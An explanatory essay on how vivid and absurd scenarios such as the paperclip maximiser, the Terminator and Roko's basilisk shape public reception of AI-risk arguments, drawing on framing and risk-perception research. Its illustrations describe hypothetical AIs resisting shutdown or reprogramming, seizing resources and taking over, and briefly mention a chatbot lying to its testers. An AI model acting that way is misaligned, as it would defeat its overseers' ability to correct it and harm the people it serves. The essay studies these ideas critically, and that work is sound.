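# Vivid and Absurd Scenarios in Public Discussion of AI Risk, and How Framing Affects the Reception of Safety Arguments

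## What do framing, vividness and absurdity mean when the subject is AI risk?

AI risk refers to the harm that artificial intelligence might do, from biased hiring decisions to human extinction. Most people encounter the subject through images and slogans, such as killer robots, a machine that turns the world into paperclips, memes, and one-sentence warnings of extinction. Psychologists and communication researchers study how these forms affect people's response to the arguments behind them, mostly with tools from older work on news, elections and public health.

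Many of the pictures go back to a single argument about goals, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) put in abstract terms in *Of myths and moonshine*. If a system optimises a quantity that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective constrains them. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible. Russell then illustrates the argument with the story of King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and finds that his food does too: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

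An article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, includes a joke about a household robot. Its owners ask for a tasty, high-protein dinner but have forgotten to buy meat, so the robot cooks their cat. In Russell's terms, the cat is an unconstrained variable, because the request specified protein and taste but didn't mention the pet.

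Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious damage, worry about loss of control, in which a capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. In conference slides, Russell (2017) explained why a machine might resist being switched off without fearing death: "It's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". Later slides by Russell add that when the objective is wrong, a better AI means a worse outcome. Researchers also worry about misuse, in which the system does what its user asks and the user wants help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. On the gravest view, either could end in human extinction or in a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, and the term existential risk covers both outcomes. Present harms are the damage that AI already does or that people expect soon, such as biased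 decisions, lost jobs or harm to children.

### Two kinds of framing

Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress and what words to use, which can change how people judge the issue. Anyone who speaks publicly about AI risk has to make these choices. Researchers distinguish equivalency framing, which gives the same facts in different words, from emphasis framing, which stresses different considerations.

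The classic case of equivalency framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They gave students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia short questionnaires in which the United States faces a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 had the same choice described in terms of deaths, between 400 people dying for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

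Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Yet Tversky and Kahneman found that 72 percent of students chose this guaranteed outcome when it was described as lives saved, and only 22 percent chose it when it was described as deaths. They report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Every option has the same expected toll, 400 dead, so arithmetic gives no reason to switch. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. The square root can stand in for a curve of that shape:

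- **Lives saved:** 200 certain survivors are worth √200, about 14.1. The gamble is worth a third of √600, about 8.2. The sure option looks better.
- **Deaths:** 400 certain deaths weigh √400, which is 20. The gamble weighs two-thirds of √600, about 16.3. The gamble looks less bad.

(Their full theory also adjusts the probabilities and lets losses weigh more than gains. The reversal needs neither.)

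An AI version might compare "a 10 percent chance that AI destroys humanity" with "a 90 percent chance that humanity survives AI". A change of time scale also qualifies. A constant risk of 1 percent a year comes to about 63 percent over a century, which sounds much worse. But it can be hard to tell whether two wordings convey the "same facts". Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, cites work by the psychologists Sher and McKenzie, who argued that logically equivalent wordings can still carry different information because the choice of wording reveals something about the speaker. A speaker who leads with the 90 percent is probably not trying to raise an alarm, and a listener who takes that into account isn't being irrational.

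Emphasis framing is a looser concept. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", and listed four functions of a frame: defining a problem, naming its cause, passing a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. A campaigner against extinction might define the problem as machines beyond human control, blame a race between companies, call the race reckless and ask for a halt. A campaigner against biased software might define the problem as unfair decisions, blame skewed data and careless deployment, and ask for an audit. Both are talking about AI risk, and they could agree on every fact and still leave their audiences with quite different ideas of what to do.

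Entman illustrates the effect of framing on opinion with an example about AIDS from a 1991 book by Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock. A majority of the American public supported the rights of people with the disease when a survey question emphasized civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when the question emphasized public health. In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman wrote that people who have just read about a consideration give it more weight as they form an opinion, which can happen without their learning anything new. This doesn't happen to everyone. Entman notes that a committed civil libertarian might reject mandatory testing however the question is worded, and that finding a frame in a text doesn't prove that it influenced the reader.

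Most messages about AI risk use emphasis framing. A columnist who writes about extinction and one who writes about lost jobs are discussing different risks, rather than wording the same fact differently. Brugman reports that about nine in ten of the frames researchers have tested in political communication are also emphasis frames. When two messages differ in content, any difference in response may come mostly from the facts rather than the presentation, so some scholars want the field to drop emphasis frames altogether. Brugman would keep both emphasis frames and rewordings of a single fact, since politicians and journalists seldom limit themselves to rewording. A result about one pair of AI messages, such as extinction and jobs, may therefore not carry over to another pair.

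### Vividness, absurdity and caricature

Vividness is how concrete, emotionally engaging and easy to picture a message is. Messages with the same emphasis can differ in vividness. For example, one writer might present extinction as a statistic, while another describes a family's last evening. Framing researchers make a related distinction between episodic frames, which follow a single case, and thematic frames, which give the wider context. Vivid messages tend to be episodic, because one teenager talking to one chatbot is easier to picture than a national rate of harm. Vividness may also affect how probable a danger seems, because people often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic.

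Absurdity is the clash between a scenario and the listener's sense of what could happen. It depends partly on the listener, and it fades over time. Most people in 1990 would have found it absurd that a computer could write passable poetry on request. Absurdity matters to persuasion because people tend to dismiss a message for its surface features before considering its merits, a habit the researcher Anders Sandberg named the silliness heuristic.

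A scenario can easily have one of these properties without the other. A story about a night nurse who watches the monitors on her ward go dark because criminals have used an AI system to break into the hospital's network is vivid, and few people would call it silly. A system that is 99.99 percent certain it has met its goal, and consumes every resource within reach to gain the last hundredth of a percent, sounds absurd but gives readers almost nothing to picture. The paperclip machine is both vivid and absurd, while Russell's sentence about unconstrained variables is neither. An experimenter who compares the paperclip story with a technical summary therefore changes both properties at once and can't tell which one affected the readers.

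A caricature is a simplified or exaggerated version of an argument that keeps the image but drops the reasoning. In the New York Times, Russell (2019) identified the standard caricature of AI risk as Hollywood's humanoid robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate humans. Russell worries about machines that exceed human decision-making and act on objectives people gave them, which requires neither consciousness nor hatred. Because the film version leaves out this mechanism, a viewer who concludes that computers cannot hate has refuted the film but not Russell's argument.

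By that test, a joke isn't necessarily a caricature. The cat dinner preserves the reasoning about incomplete instructions but distorts it slightly. The Future of Life Institute's robot fails because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. Russell's version doesn't depend on that misunderstanding. A system could predict the owners' grief perfectly and still cook the cat if its objective gave grief no weight. Someone who knows the argument only from the joke may think that smarter machines will solve the problem.

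A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat to the audience. It can be vivid, but it can also work without imagery, as in "Smoking kills."

### Attention, belief and action

A message can "work" by affecting attention, belief or action, and studies measure these in different ways. Attention is whether people notice a message, click on it, share it or remember it. Belief is what they take to be true or likely, such as the probability they give to an AI catastrophe this century. Action is what they do, such as voting, donating, signing a petition or phoning a legislator. A survey question about whether someone *would* sign a petition measures an intention, which takes little effort to state.

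News reports often confuse concern with salience, two measures that lie between belief and action. Concern is how worried people say they are when an interviewer asks about a risk. Salience is how high they rank the issue among those that matter to them. (Entman uses "salience" for how noticeable a piece of information is within a text, which is closer to attention.) A voter can give extinction from AI a one-in-ten chance, tell a pollster that she is very concerned, and still rank it below rent, health care and crime when asked what matters most to her. Her concern is sincere, but it may not affect her vote. A teenager who forwards the cat joke to forty friends attracts a good deal of attention, but perhaps changes no one's beliefs, including his own.

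### How to read a survey experiment

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, then ask them all the same questions and compare their answers. A typical experiment on AI might recruit 2,000 adults online and give half of them a short article about the dangers of AI and the other half a neutral definition of the term. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and prior opinion, so researchers can attribute any difference in answers larger than chance would produce to the article. An ordinary poll can show that people who watch films about killer robots worry more about AI, but not whether the films caused the worry or people who were already worried chose to watch them.

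Interpreting a study's result requires knowing what the comparison group read. If one group reads a frightening article and the other reads nothing, the study measures the effect of the whole article, including any plain information in it. To isolate the effect of vividness, researchers need to give the comparison group an article of similar length that makes the same points soberly.

The effect size is how big the difference between groups is, usually measured in percentage points for yes-or-no answers. In the disease problem it was 50 points, from 72 down to 22. With about 150 students in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 10 points either way, so the effect is far too large to be an accident of sampling. A 4-point gap would have been indistinguishable from zero in groups of that size, and detecting it reliably would take more than 1,200 people in each group. Another common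 mistake is to assume that a "statistically significant" difference is an important one. The term means only that chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. In a very large sample, a 1-point difference can be statistically significant but may still be too small to matter.

When answers are on a scale, researchers often measure an effect by dividing the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Suppose worry about AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, averages 4.0 in the control group and 4.3 among those who read the article, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The effect is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2 standard deviations, which by convention counts as small. If people were paired at random, one from each group, the person who read the article would be more worried in about 56 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent if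 the article had no effect.

Most such experiments question people within minutes of the reading, while the message is still fresh. Some respondents will also have guessed what the researchers hope to find. Outside the survey, someone who reads a warning about AI may soon see an advertisement for an AI assistant or a column mocking the warning. To test whether effects last, researchers can question the same people again days or weeks later. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a systematic review of experiments that did so, gives some reason for confidence, since most of them found effects that outlived the first exposure. But how long the effects lasted depended heavily on whether people also met competing frames, and the review found little evidence on how long framing changes emotions or behaviour.

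## Which strange scenarios became the best-known pictures of AI risk?

The two best-known pictures of AI risk are the paperclip maximiser and the Terminator, the robot assassin of the 1984 film. The paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. People have retold the story for more than twenty years. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), an article for people who work with data, claims that it has shaped AI safety research more than almost any other single idea. Researchers have spent years distancing themselves from the Terminator.

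### Who thought of the paperclips?

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), mentions paperclips twice. Its subject is superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The first mention is in a list of ways such a mind might differ from a human one. It might want only to serve people, he writes, or its goal might be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it might resist any attempt to change that goal.

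Later in the paper, Bostrom described how well-meaning programmers could make a big mistake in designing the goal system, leading the machine to transform first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Nobody in either passage asks the machine to make paperclips. Bostrom still concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help protect them from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

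Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who later founded the forum LessWrong, had already used the example in a March 2003 message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. He wrote that a hostile AI might have no human qualities, only computing power devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. He added that this goal looks stupid to people only because they judge it by their whole moral outlook.

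Bostrom presented his paper at a conference more than four months later, but he must have written it earlier, so the dates don't show who had the idea first. His paper cites Yudkowsky on two other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky believes he wrote an even earlier and fuller message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

Reference pages written by people in the field have changed whom they credit with the paperclip story. An old version of LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* credited Bostrom. Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer*, on a sister site for researchers, instead credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* then credited only Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. Outside the field the credit usually goes to Bostrom, as in Know Your Meme's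 *Paperclip Maximizer* and Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips*, which is about a computer game that brought the story to a much larger audience.

### Two lessons from one story

In the popular version of the paperclip scenario, a factory owner tells an extremely capable AI to make as many paperclips as it can. He means as many as he can sell, but he doesn't say so. The system buys wire, then wire mills, then mines. Switching it off would mean fewer paperclips, so it makes sure that nobody can. Eventually it takes people apart for their atoms. At every step it does what the owner said, so the fault lies in his order, as it did in King Midas's wish. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the goal people gave the system differs from what they wanted.

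The current LessWrong entry, which Yudkowsky and others last edited in October 2025, defines the machine exactly. It values a future by the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, and it always takes the action that it expects to lead to the highest total. Because value rises in proportion to this total, without limit, long shots become very attractive. A cautious factory manager would choose a guaranteed trillion paperclips over a one-in-a-billion chance of using all the iron in the Earth, which is enough for roughly 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips of one gram each. The machine would choose the gamble, because it yields 2 × 10¹⁸ paperclips on average, two million times as many as the guaranteed trillion (if they all last equally long).

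The same definition explains why the machine wouldn't agree to be reprogrammed. It judges every choice by its present goal, and a future version that cared about something else would make fewer paperclips.

Yudkowsky says he had a different failure in mind, which begins with how developers build AI systems. They don't write a goal into a modern system line by line. They train it, which means that an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal settings again and again in whatever direction improves its score. The unwanted goal could then arise as follows:

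1. The developers want something sensible, such as healthy patients, and they reward behaviour that seems to serve it.
2. Training reinforces whatever internal goal produces that behaviour. While the system is still weak, many different goals would produce it, because pleasing the developers is the best available move for all of them.
3. The system ends up with one of these goals. Nobody picked it, and its good behaviour doesn't reveal which one it is.
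4. Once the system is powerful enough to pursue the goal directly, the most efficient way to satisfy it turns out to be something that never came up in training. In Yudkowsky's example, this is an enormous number of tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips.

This is a failure of inner alignment. Natural selection is a rough parallel. It favoured ancestors who left many descendants and produced people who like sweet food and use contraception.

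The two lessons call for different remedies. The factory owner could have asked for ten thousand paperclips and then a halt, and a system that understood and cared about his intentions would have protected him even if his order was careless. Better wording does not fix a goal that arose in training. Whether the developers asked for ten paperclips or world peace, a powerful enough system might fill the world with molecular squiggles.

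The stories are the same, however, once the machine has its goal. Both assume that great intelligence can go with almost any goal, which researchers call the orthogonality thesis. They also assume instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. According to the Alignment Forum entry, the maximiser's inventors meant it to illustrate these two claims. A reader who takes away the "wrong" lesson about where the goal came from can still learn both.

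### From paperclips to squiggles

On 27 October 2022, Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that the popular story taught the wrong lesson. When the discussion turned to the version in which an order is taken too literally, he replied that this was exactly the misunderstanding he meant, and that the lesson people drew from it was false and not valuable. He had publicly described the tiny molecular shapes in 2018, but many of his readers were still surprised. They had met the literal version in introductions by people who broadly agreed with him.

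By April 2023 the Alignment Forum editors had renamed their entry "squiggle maximizer", with a historical note about the two readings. They also explained that the example used paperclips because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, carry little sense of danger or emotional weight. That made them an odd choice for what became a popular image, but the mismatch between paperclips and the end of the world is probably a large part of why people remember it.

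Several commenters defended the paperclip story. Some thought it was useful because a newcomer can grasp it in one sentence and nobody believes events will follow it exactly. Others said its literal lesson was also true, since it makes the same point as Russell's argument about unconstrained variables. One asked why molecular squiggles were any more likely than paperclips or anything else, and found no argument that they were.

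The defenders also appealed to history, where they have the better case. Bostrom blamed programmers who design the goal badly, which is closer to a faulty order than to a goal that emerges in training. He ended the passage by warning us to be careful what we wish for. The popular version is therefore a fair reading of Bostrom, even if it misses what Yudkowsky meant. Yudkowsky's own message of March 2003 also gives him little support, because it describes a machine with an absurd goal without explaining how the machine got it.

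One commenter supported Yudkowsky's unease for a different reason, pointing out that no company would tell a powerful AI to maximise paperclips, and that people who rightly reject the scenario may go on to reject the whole subject. The new name hasn't solved that problem, because few people outside the field use it. A TDWI article from May 2026, for example, is still about paperclips. Its writer says that nobody expects a machine with that literal goal, but that the example shows what happens when a capable system pursues a badly specified goal, which is the lesson Yudkowsky called false.

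### Terminators in Cambridge

In 2012 a group at the University of Cambridge announced plans for a research project on threats to human survival, including future technologies. The project later became the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford who worked with Bostrom, collected the resulting newspaper headlines in a post for Oxford's blog Practical Ethics. In one, a "Terminator centre" was to open at Cambridge. In another, "boffins" feared the "RISE of the MACHINES" and readers were more likely to die from robots than from cancer. The usual illustration was a robot's head with red eyes.

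Autonomous machines were one item on the project's list. Sandberg described four steps by which a topic like this becomes a story about Terminators:

1. **Contrast makes news.** Reporters look for an extreme or unusual combination, and staid old Cambridge studying wild future threats is a good one. It doesn't matter if readers find the story silly, provided they don't find it dull.
2. **Editors illustrate it from shared culture.** For most people the picture of automation gone wrong is the Terminator, so editors use it even when the researchers have carefully explained that they worry about something else.
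3. **Outlets copy each other.** They run their own versions or comment on earlier ones, and each round adds distortion.
4. **Everyone learns from the result.** People pick up their idea of the subject from this coverage, and some of them are the journalists who will write the next story.

The fourth step makes the process a loop, because the reporter assigned to the next AI study and the picture editor already assume that the subject is killer robots. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest. Sandberg thought the outcome was entertaining but a poor basis for decisions, because it made the study of AI threats look like a pastime for boffins and made the subject easier to dismiss through what he called the silliness heuristic.

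His account is plausible, but it rests on one burst of coverage that he chose, and he had a stake in how newspapers treated this kind of risk because he researched it himself. He didn't measure how often outlets copied one another or what readers concluded. A proper test would follow one announcement from the press release through successive articles and record when the robots first appeared.

Sandberg's post also contains an accidental forecast. His example of a danger too silly to deserve a research grant was demon summoning. He wrote that most of his readers would shake their heads at a proposal to investigate its global risks, and that many people would put the risks of machine intelligence in the same category.

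### Summoning the demon

Two years later Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made the comparison in earnest. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a critical review of writing on AI and existential risk, quotes his 2014 warnings that AI was "our biggest existential threat" and that people risked summoning a demon by building it. Musk told his audience that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out.

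Musk's phrase "summoning the demon" describes overconfident engineers quite well, and it includes the loss of control that safety researchers worry about. But a demon is malicious before anyone summons it, unlike the paperclip machine, which has no ill will toward anyone. A listener who knows the subject only from Musk's phrase will expect the danger to come from malice, which is the same mistake that Russell found in Hollywood's robots. The phrase also had advantages over any academic paper because it was three words long and came from a famous man whose companies use AI.

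Academics, like film-makers and businessmen, have imagined AI with a mind like ours. Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases of academic publications in September 2024 and read 81 peer-reviewed articles on AI and existential risk. A considerable share of them tied the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or a similar mental state. One author expected AI to develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot is meant to show that no such awareness is necessary.

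Bareis and colleagues want researchers and regulators to focus less on worst cases and more on how companies and governments already use AI, and their selection of articles suits that argument. They excluded blogs, books and commentaries, which they say dominate this debate. Yudkowsky, for example, has published mostly on blogs and forums. The finding shows that some scholars write about conscious machines, but it's weak evidence about what technical safety researchers believe.

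### A basilisk that mockery kept alive

Some scenarios have become well known although almost nobody defends them. The clearest case is Roko's basilisk, named after a LessWrong user called Roko and a mythical beast that kills with a glance. In 2010 Roko argued, roughly, that if a future superintelligence will do enormous good, every day of delay before it exists costs lives, so it has a reason to want people in the past to hurry. It might therefore decide to punish those who knew it could exist and didn't help build it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. The threat could only influence people who had thought of it, so reading the argument is supposed to put the reader in danger.

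There are good reasons not to fear this threat. Once the machine exists, punishing people can't make it exist any earlier, so it would use up resources and gain nothing. Defenders of the argument have to reply that a machine might bind itself to carry out such threats, and that people in the past could predict this well enough to respond to it. Even then, it is just as easy to imagine a machine that punishes those who *did* help, and the argument gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

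Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the forum for several years. This made the basilisk better known than the argument could have. Journalists now had a story about clever people scared of an idea, and they told it because it was funny and strange. In 2018, gossip columns reported that Musk and the musician Grimes had got together over a pun on the basilisk's name.

By then, the basilisk's name alone was enough for a joke. A year earlier, the arts organisation Rhizome had published a piece on the paperclip game titled *Bostrom's Basilisk*. *Bostrom's Basilisk* called Bostrom a "court philosopher" to technology billionaires and made fun of his book *Superintelligence*. The basilisk wasn't Bostrom's idea, and the paperclip argument doesn't depend on it. But a reader who met both in the same article could easily have associated the two, and Sandberg had warned that ridicule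 spreads from one idea to another in this way.

### How much of the coverage is about catastrophe?

Despite pictures like these, public discussion of AI probably isn't mostly about doom. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) provide the broadest evidence, an analysis of 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million tweets from January 2018 to April 2023. The tweets came from verified accounts, which at the time belonged largely to organisations, journalists and public figures.

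The researchers used software to find topics rather than choosing them in advance. The software placed each word as a point in a mathematical space, with words used in similar contexts close together. It then found recurring directions in that space, each marking a topic, and the researchers named each topic by looking at the nearest words. They named one topic "existential risk" because its nearest words included "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out".

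Anthis and colleagues list nearly 70 of these topics. Only four are clearly about catastrophe or something close to it: existential risk, campaigns about such risks, killer robots and dystopia. About as many concern work, including job replacement, retraining and the Hollywood strike. Bias, surveillance, misinformation and online hate cover present harms. Most of the others are about products, companies and uses of AI, such as smart speakers, robot vacuum cleaners, chips, venture capital, cancer, surgery and self-driving cars.

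Even the four overstate the amount of science fiction. The words closest to "killer robots" include "Putin" and "Pentagon", so people who used the phrase were often talking about weapons that armies might buy. "Autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop" also appear under the campaigns about existential risk. The word "Terminator" appears in a separate topic about films, next to "RoboCop" and "Bumblebee".

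The newspapers also focused more on the components of AI systems, such as smart-home devices, and the tweets more on social issues, such as European law. The topic of existential risk came from the tweets. Someone who followed AI mainly on Twitter could therefore have formed a gloomier view of it than a newspaper reader. Similarly, Anthis and colleagues point out that people whose personal experience of AI comes from surgery and cancer treatment may see it very differently from those who know it from bias, dystopia and existential risk.

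A list of topics shows how varied the discussion is, but one topic may fill a thousand times as many articles as another, so four topics out of 70 doesn't mean 6 percent of coverage. Catastrophe is almost certainly a minority theme, but the list doesn't show how small a minority. Even 2 percent of the newspaper articles would be more than 7,000 pieces, enough for a regular reader to come across the subject many times.

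Any such share also depends on what counts as an article about AI. Anthis and colleagues searched for "bot", "big data" and "autonomous vehicle" as well as "artificial intelligence", which brought in many stories about cars and customer service that had nothing to do with human extinction. Catastrophe would make up a larger share of the results in a narrower search. In an older study, which Anthis and colleagues cite, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined thirty years of New York Times coverage and found that both fear of losing control of AI and hope for its use in health care had grown. Neither study covers the past two years, when the balance may have changed again.

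## Why do vivid scenarios get more attention than sober ones?

Newspapers write about AI mostly as a product or a threat to jobs, yet people who have never read a paper on AI safety know the Terminator and may have heard of the paperclip thought experiment. A message about AI has to be clicked, shared and remembered, and striking messages tend to have an advantage at each step. The advantage can be surprisingly small, and people who notice a message don't necessarily believe it.

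### What makes people click?

Some of the best evidence comes from Upworthy, a website that became famous for clickbait in the 2010s. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) draws on records of 22,743 of these tests, with about 105,000 headlines. Its main estimates come from the 12,448 tests in which the wording differed. Because the headlines in each test led to the same story, the story can't explain why one did better than another.

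In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1 percent. On average, 1.39 percent of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so another negative word would raise that to about 1.42 percent, or 32 extra clicks for every 100,000 views. That matters to a website with hundreds of millions of views, but the effect on any one reader is small.

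The researchers had also expected words of fear, anger and sadness to attract clicks, but only sadness words did. Fear words slightly reduced clicks, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may encourage sharing, which is public, more than reading, which is private, but they had no data on sharing to test this. If they are right, a headline about killer robots might be shared widely among friends even if fewer people click on it.

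Negative headlines aren't always vivid. The most common negative words in Upworthy's headlines were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", none of which is easy to picture. In one test, 0.92 percent of viewers clicked on a headline about a woman raped at work whose boss tries to silence her. Only 0.21 percent clicked on another headline for the same story, which asked people who support the troops to give up 12 minutes. The first headline was more concrete, but it also gave a much better idea of what the story was about, which may be why more people clicked on it.

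Two research groups got almost identical results from the Upworthy data before they learned of each other and began working together, according to *A new take on an old adage*, an article from LMU, one of the universities involved. Their agreement makes an error in the analysis less likely. But the results come from one website more than a decade ago, and its headlines drew fewer clicks over time, perhaps because readers got used to the style.

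### Why some dangers seem like warnings

Some dangers get far more attention than others that kill more people. In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards for qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. Two dimensions, which he called "dread risk" and "unknown risk", explained most of the differences in the ratings. Dread risk is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in whom they harm. Unknown risk is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

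Dread was the better predictor of public opinion. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. In one of the studies, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it 20th, because their rankings followed expected deaths per year much more closely.

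Slovic also explained why an accident that harms few people can become enormous news. A train crash that kills dozens may cause little alarm among people who weren't involved, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor suggests to people that its operators don't understand their own technology and that worse may follow. Slovic's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter rules for nuclear power and more opposition to it.

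An AI beyond human control would score high on nearly every characteristic in both of Slovic's dimensions. Biased hiring software is unfair and hard to observe, but it doesn't threaten to kill everyone at once. By this reasoning, extinction should attract attention even from people who consider it unlikely, and a minor incident, such as a chatbot lying to its testers, may make headlines because it seems to be a sign of what is coming. But Slovic's evidence compares different hazards, so it doesn't show that people will worry more about the same hazard if someone describes it in more frightening terms.

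### What survives retelling?

In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson and seven colleagues, including Slovic, described how such news spreads, a process they called the social amplification of risk. Scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and friends each select part of the news about an accident or a warning, add their own interpretation and pass it on. People then act on what they hear, for instance by avoiding a product, protesting or demanding new laws. These reactions also become news and can hurt companies or regions that had nothing to do with the original event. The process can also work in reverse, so that people hear too little about a familiar risk that kills many.

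Kasperson and his colleagues proposed a framework but didn't measure how much each retelling amplifies a signal. Sandberg's loop, in which a Cambridge research project became a "Terminator centre", is a small example of such amplification.

A hypothetical example shows how powerful selection could be. Suppose researchers make 1,000 public statements about AI, 900 sober and 100 vivid. Reporters have a 2 percent chance of passing on each sober statement and a 20 percent chance of passing on each vivid one. Their readers then pass statements on at the same rates.

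| | Sober statements | Vivid statements | Vivid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After one round | 18 | 20 | 53% |
| After two rounds | 0.36 | 4 | 92% |

(The numbers are averages, which is why a third of a statement can survive.)

The researchers made nine sober statements for every vivid one, but people are ten times as likely to pass on a vivid statement. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of vivid to sober by ten, from 1 to 9 at the start to 100 to 9 after two rounds. Someone who hears only what remains will think that the researchers talk about little except robots and doom, even though nobody in this chain lies or wants AI to sound frightening.

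The example depends on that tenfold preference. With an advantage of only 2.3 percent, the effect of one negative word in an Upworthy headline, it would take about 101 rounds to reach the 53 percent that the example reaches in one. Real preferences probably lie between the two. Since catastrophe is a minority theme in actual coverage of AI, reporters must also be selecting for other things, such as whether a product is new.

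### What comes to mind

The stories that survive can affect how likely people think a danger is, through the availability heuristic. In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of names. Some lists contained 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and others contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of the 99 listeners asked whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. The famous names were easier to recall, so the listeners thought there were more of them.

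In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply this to the news about Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They expect people who remember his story to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories like his became prominent in August 2025. The searches are evidence about attention, and their timing alone can't show what prompted them.

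People have no past cases of human extinction to remember, but they can remember films about it. It's not obvious whether these films make the risk seem more or less plausible. A scene from *The Terminator* makes an AI takeover easier to imagine, but viewers also know that it's fiction.

### Attention without belief

In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments on whether vivid messages persuade people better than dull ones, and found surprisingly little evidence that they do. Concrete, colourful language usually persuaded people no better than plain language with the same content, and pictures made little consistent difference. Stories about individuals did often influence people more than statistics, but Taylor and Thompson pointed out that this may be because people are bad at using statistics rather than because the stories are vivid.

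They also suggested why everyday experience seems to show otherwise. A volunteer in an experiment usually has one message to read and nothing else to do, so she reads the dull version as carefully as the vivid one. At home, where the message competes with everything else on her phone, she might never open the dull version.

A vivid article can win over more people than a sober one without being more persuasive to those who read it. Suppose 10,000 people see a sober article about AI risk in their feeds, and another 10,000 see a vivid one that makes the same argument. One percent read the sober article and 5 percent read the vivid one. Each article convinces a tenth of its readers, so the sober one wins over 10 people and the vivid one wins over 50. Then suppose researchers recruit 400 people and assign half to read each article. Each one convinces 20 people, and the researchers correctly conclude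 that vividness didn't make the argument more persuasive.

A vivid article can also persuade fewer people than a sober one, even with more readers. If the vivid article had 500 readers and convinced only one in a hundred, because the rest took it for science fiction, it would persuade 5 people. The sober article would persuade 10 of its 100 readers.

A message test by Trippenbach and colleagues may be an example of this. They asked 1,063 Americans to compare short messages about AI and pick the most and least compelling. One message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Respondents had to look at every message they compared, so a striking line gained little from being hard to ignore. But this is only one message, and people may have disliked it for reasons unrelated to vividness.

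### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

Detail does seem to change belief in one way, because it can make a particular sequence of events look more probable than it is. Every detail in a forecast is another thing that could turn out wrong, so "A and B will happen" can never be more probable than "B will happen". Judging it more probable is what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

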